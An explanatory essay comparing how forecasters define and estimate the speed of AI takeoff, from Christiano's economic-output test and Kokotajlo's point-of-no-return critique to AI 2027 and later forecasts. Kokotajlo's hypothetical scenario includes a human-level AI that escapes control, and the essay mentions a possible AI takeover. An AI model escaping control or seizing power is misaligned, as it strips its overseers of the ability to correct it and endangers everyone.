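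The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could develop gradually and still count as fast. If AI's output starts tiny and grows much faster than everything else, it hardly affects total output until it is about to dominate it. A long reply disputes this, apparently written by Christiano, since the writer refers to the 2018 forecast as his own.

The reply uses a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays constant and AI output grows by a factor of *g* every year. The first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2) times human output. The test depends on how much world output grew in the four years before that.

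| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the whole economy in the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | twice human output | 2.9 times | slow |
| 3 times | equal to human output | 1.98 times | on the boundary |
| 4 times | half of human output | 1.5 times | fast |
| 6 times | a quarter of human output | 1.25 times | fast |

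At threefold growth, the economy falls just short of doubling in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would be enough to complete the doubling. The writer thought AI output was growing faster than threefold when he replied. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but almost all of it was for cases close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to a sudden leap.

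He expected takeoff to be slower than in the model for several reasons. People and AI produce more together than separately, so AI would raise output before it could replace anyone. He saw perhaps a 30% chance that having AI do short tasks while people do long ones would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Capital would also grow more slowly than AI labour, and investment might already have stopped surging. A commenter replied that people and AI would complement each other too little to matter for forecasts, which would make a fast takeoff more likely.

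If most AI systems worked on AI research while only a small minority of people did, progress could also speed up once AI equalled millions of workers, long before it equalled billions. The reply accepts that, depending on how accountants value that research, some reasonable measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one.

### Kokotajlo's case against output

Kokotajlo argues that forecasters shouldn't define takeoff by economic output. He focuses instead on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow. There is no strong reason to expect them at the same time, and he thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

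Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. Yet world output stayed roughly on its old trend until around 1850, so someone who waited for the economic statistics would have noticed the change about 150 years late. He warns against relying heavily on this comparison, since other cases might fit AI just as well.

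He also describes two hypothetical scenarios in which the output test gives the wrong answer. In one, useful AI products take years to spread, so people see plenty of warnings and several groups develop powerful systems, but the economy hardly changes. Much better AI then arrives, and growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. The output test classes this as fast, although people had years to prepare. In the other, a government gathers the country's computing power and suddenly creates a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon escapes control but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

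Kokotajlo prefers to judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether accidents have served as warnings, how many groups have comparable systems, and how aware people are of the danger. He accepts that this gives no precise threshold. Two forecasters could disagree about whether people had enough warning in a given year, whereas the output test produces a number.

Christiano wasn't convinced. According to Kokotajlo, he replied that companies could develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, and so would have time to deploy them in the months or years before much better versions appeared. This is plausible for the first stage of the two-stage scenario, which takes a year or two, but hardly for the second, which takes six weeks.

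### Milestones and compressed years

Measuring takeoff by the time between capability milestones leaves out the delay before new capabilities affect the economy. Davidson, for example, measures the time from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do 100%. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, uses a longer series of milestones. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts with the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and ends with superintelligence, which is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

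The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) come between these. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. A company could reach it while its people were still useful, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone.

The definitions can also shift slightly between forecasts. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defined TED-AI as at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while the project's November update describes it as better than them. An AI that only just equals the experts meets the first definition and could mark the start of the acceleration phase, while one that clearly beats them is close to the end of that phase.

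Forecasts may also concern events other than these milestones. In his review of the latest forecasts, Mowshowitz distinguishes the arrival of a particular ability from its physical effects, the point of no return, the time when people no longer take part in AI research, and a visible takeover. A forecast of five years until superintelligence is different from a forecast of five years until the point of no return, even if both are called AI timelines.

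Davidson and Houlden state their probabilities in terms of how many years of AI progress are compressed into one. This measure captures how much AI changes, but it depends on the baseline and the length of the period, and forecasters can apply it to only part of AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about the growth of effective compute. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the median expert gave about a 20% chance of threefold acceleration and the median superforecaster 18%. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing was unlikely, so they expected most of any increase to come from software.

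A six-week phase requires far more than a threefold acceleration, so someone who gives a threefold acceleration a 20% chance would have to give a six-week phase a lower chance.

### One path on all four yardsticks

Suppose AI takes two years to go from partial automation to near-human ability and then six weeks to become superhuman. In those six weeks, it makes as much progress as it would have made in three years at the old pace. In the 46 weeks before that, it improves at twice the old pace. Businesses adopt it slowly. World output grows by 4% in the first year after superhuman systems appear, and the growth rate then rises by half each year, to 6%, 9% and 13.5% in the next three years.

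| Yardstick | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's classes, from near-human to superhuman | 6 weeks | between fast and moderate |
| Bostrom's classes, from partial automation to superhuman | just over 2 years | moderate |
| Christiano's output test | the economy doubles within four years by the end of year 7, and within one year only in year 9 | slow |
| Time between the near-human and superhuman milestones | 6 weeks | very fast |
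| Progress during the 6 weeks | 3 years, or 26 times the old pace | very fast |
| Progress during the whole year that ends with superhuman systems | just under 5 years | fast |

On this path, an AI company could see a very fast takeoff, and an economist could correctly report a slow one seven years later. Even when speed is measured by how many years of progress are compressed into a period, it falls from 26 times the old pace over six weeks to less than five times over a year. Annual figures may therefore understate how steep a path forecasters are describing.

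Takeoff can also be slow when measured by capability milestones but fast when measured by economic output. AI might take twenty years to go from near-human to superhuman while regulations kept it out of most work. If governments then lifted the rules all at once, and enough robots and factories were ready, output could double in a year without an earlier four-year doubling.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

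AI 2027, published in April 2025, measures takeoff by milestones. It depicts AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

The scenario also gives speed-up factors for the start and end of that year, which Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* puts at 5 for the first superhuman coder and 2,500 for superintelligence. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many of these coders as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Together, these make a 900-fold increase in labour. Davidson and Houlden assume the same increase, but for all of AI research, while the superhuman coder only carries out experiments and doesn't have to choose them.

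Second Thoughts multiplies four improvements to show how research might go 2,500 times as fast. AI might choose experiments that teach 10 times as much, learn 5 times as much from each one, avoid mistakes that would have wasted half of the experiments, and need only a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Each improvement would be a remarkable achievement, and the full speedup requires all four.

Suppose the factor rose from 5 to 2,500 over a year at a steady percentage rate. The first three years' worth of progress would take 13 weeks, and the next three about five weeks. By the middle of the year, three years' worth would take nine days. AI 2027 therefore contains phases of weeks and even days, but only after months of acceleration.

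Second Thoughts explains that these "years" are measured at the pace people would achieve at that moment without AI, not at the historical pace, and that people might by then be running out of easy improvements. If unassisted progress had fallen to a quarter of today's pace, a factor of 2,500 would mean progress 625 times as fast as today's.

Second Thoughts doubts even the initial factor of 5, because coding is only part of the work and developers would have to reach this stage without dramatic help from AI.

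The later stages leave almost no time to learn from real use. Waymo had spent years testing its self-driving cars before it rented a San Francisco car park for idle ones and discovered that they honked at each other all night. For AI 2027's timeline to hold, companies would have to find nearly all such problems in simulation, in every field of intellectual work. According to AI 2027, AI would pick up the necessary judgement from large coding projects and could then apply it elsewhere.

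### A scenario both behind and ahead of schedule

By February 2026, quantitative measures of AI had progressed at about 65% of the rate in AI 2027, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. If that rate continued, the takeoff would last about a year and a half instead of one year, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to 75%.

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts had moved further past 2027. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, partly because it projected less help from AI before then. In the April update, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

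Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, concludes that the AI-driven speed-up implied by the assessment, a factor of 1.7, is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a large speed-up below 4%. They all now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028.

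They reached these forecasts by comparing several methods.

| Method | Predicted arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gains exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
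| Extending the growth in software speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic and several depend on METR's interpretation of that data. The second method uses the kind of self-reports that METR considers very weak evidence. Davidson's model assumes that the explosion happens, although its likelihood is in dispute.

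The February date is especially uncertain because it comes from the few model runs with this much acceleration, which had a very low probability in the model. Those runs tend to have extreme settings. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They looked for reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. If METR's figure is too high, the model may have been less wrong than they think.

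Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress in 2027 but puts the chance of SAR that year somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date by a lot.

AI progress can be behind the AI 2027 schedule on measured abilities and ahead of it on how much AI helps research. Naam's data on messy tasks also shows progress behind schedule. Whether measured abilities or research help matters more for takeoff depends on whether a company can keep speeding up its research with systems weaker than those in the scenario.

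### How a slow start could lead to weeks

Chan's co-authors on a September 2026 paper include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into "months or less", which includes weeks but doesn't require them. Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

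*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives no overall probability but calculates how long one acceleration would take. It averages past estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, once AI has fully automated AI research, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and software is then improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

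In the same calculation, the next eight doublings, equal to the software part of three years' progress, would take about six and a half weeks. The calculation therefore produces a phase of weeks, but only after almost a year and a half in which the changes would look much more gradual. It assumes that returns to research stay constant and that chips, data, hard tasks and long training runs don't slow progress. It also leaves out any immediate jump in the speed of software progress when AI takes over, and such a jump would shorten the gradual period.

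This paper isn't entirely independent of the other estimates, because Davidson and Eth co-wrote it and the returns it uses come from Ho and Whitfill, who believe existing data can't settle the question. Its author list shows that prominent people at universities and rival companies take an explosion seriously, but that isn't new evidence that one would be fast.

Christiano is more specific about dates. In November 2026 he gave the three public Hinton Lectures, speaking for himself although he had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's introduction of him, he expects AI's abilities to improve much faster within a year or two, once AI automates AI research as it has already automated mathematics.

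His argument about speed centers on a comparison with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than were made in the whole previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing for experiments, but it also attracts far more money and attention. The comparison is weakest on experiments, because a mathematician can check a proof without waiting for a training run.

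Christiano saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years, and thought it reasonably likely that AI would make another ten years' worth of progress before any slowdown. In an interview that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slowed development. Mowshowitz also reports him saying that AI could make ten years of progress in one. At that average pace, a gap of three years' progress would still take months to cross, though the final part could go faster.

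These timelines are unusually short even by the standards of people who worry about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the consensus among AI safety researchers is to expect extreme risks within a few years, not a few months, but that their warnings have recently become much more urgent.

Christiano's one-in-three case could easily count as a fast takeoff under his own 2018 test. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output doubled during 2028, no four-year doubling would have come first, because output hasn't come close to doubling since 2024. But if superintelligence needed ten years to build enough factories and robots, the same capability takeoff could still count as slow.

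### Slower and gradual forecasts

A forecaster can expect AI to speed up its own progress without expecting this to start soon or to produce superintelligence within weeks. In August 2026, before METR's report, Greenblatt described a feedback loop that would produce four to five years of progress in one year, according to a summary of his interview in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). He said AI could fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and reach superintelligence by 2032 or 2033. Those milestones are about two years apart, and even at five times the old pace, three years of progress would take about seven months.

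Ord expects transformative AI in about a decade. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he also argues for broad timelines, which spread the probability over many years. Unlike Greenblatt, he questions whether AI improving itself will work at all, as well as when it would happen.

The best-known gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published the same month as AI 2027. They expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. This is mainly a forecast about impact takeoff, and it is compatible with quick progress inside an AI company, but not with the later parts of AI 2027, in which superintelligence transforms the world within a few years. In November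 2025, the AI Futures Project published a post on what the two views have in common.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time between them | Main driver | Assumed brakes | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | superhuman coder | superintelligence | most of 2027 | AI doing AI research | an allowance for unexpected delays | superhuman coder more likely than not within about two years, but a significant chance of no superintelligence before 2100 |
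| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | SAR | TED-AI | less than a year if both arrive in 2027 | AI doing AI research | no substantial deliberate slowdown | SAR likely in 2027, and 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues (September 2026) | full automation of AI research | software progress ten times as fast | about 1.5 years | AI improving software | diminishing returns, but no shortage of chips or data | no overall figure |
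| Christiano (November 2026) | AI of late 2026 | superintelligence | a year or less | AI doing AI research | no slowdown | about one in three |
| *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) | AI of 2025 | transformed economy and society | decades | gradual adoption | slow change in organisations | no overall figure |

None of these forecasts goes from its starting point to its end point in a few weeks. AI 2027 reaches a pace that fast during its year of takeoff, and Chan and colleagues' calculation reaches one after about a year and a half. Lifland and colleagues allow for anything up to several months between their two milestones. Christiano sets an upper limit of a year but doesn't say how the time divides. Byrnes thinks a single training run might be enough for the whole transition, but he expects it to come from a new kind of algorithm, not from language models improving themselves.

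The two-stage scenario can still match AI 2027 or Chan and colleagues' calculation if near-human systems appear late in the acceleration. Those forecasts start from automated coding and automated AI research, and a system could take over either while lacking many other human skills. The months of acceleration would then fall in the first stage, leaving a few weeks for the second. If near-human systems appear at the same time as automated research, the second stage must include those months.

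### Disagreements of fact and of definition

Restating two forecasts with the same milestone, date and conditions can show whether they conflict. Christiano's one in three and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% could both follow from the same beliefs, even though Christiano's probability is lower. His forecast was for AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year of mid-November. The project's was for TED-AI by the end of 2027, which is an easier milestone with a slightly later deadline.

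Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree about a fact, because both discuss the chance of the same milestone, SAR, for the same year and without a deliberate slowdown. The project thinks it is more likely than not, and he thinks it is slightly less likely than not. Although only the project would announce an intelligence explosion in 2027 in a headline, the disagreement is small.

Ord's figure of a decade and Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year are harder to reconcile. They may differ partly because the two define "transformative" differently, and partly because their interviews were four months apart, during which METR published its report. But Ord also doubts that self-improvement will work, and that doubt doesn't depend on how transformative AI is defined.

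Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about forecasts of human-level AI in general. They find that much apparent disagreement arises because some people forecast technical capability, others deployment, and others the transformation of society. But people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and use the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

Forecasters who define takeoff the same way still disagree, mostly about the feedback loop. They differ on whether AI's judgement in research will keep improving as fast as its coding, how far small experiments can replace large ones, and whether skills learned inside a data centre will work outside it. When they measure takeoff by output, they also disagree about how much AI needs people and machinery to be productive.

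If Anthropic or OpenAI reached SAR in 2027, outsiders could see whether TED-AI followed in weeks, months or years, provided the company told them. If SAR had not been reached by the start of 2028 and nobody had slowed development, the AI Futures Project's main forecast would have been wrong. Chan and colleagues' calculation would be unaffected, because it covers only the period after AI has fully automated AI research.
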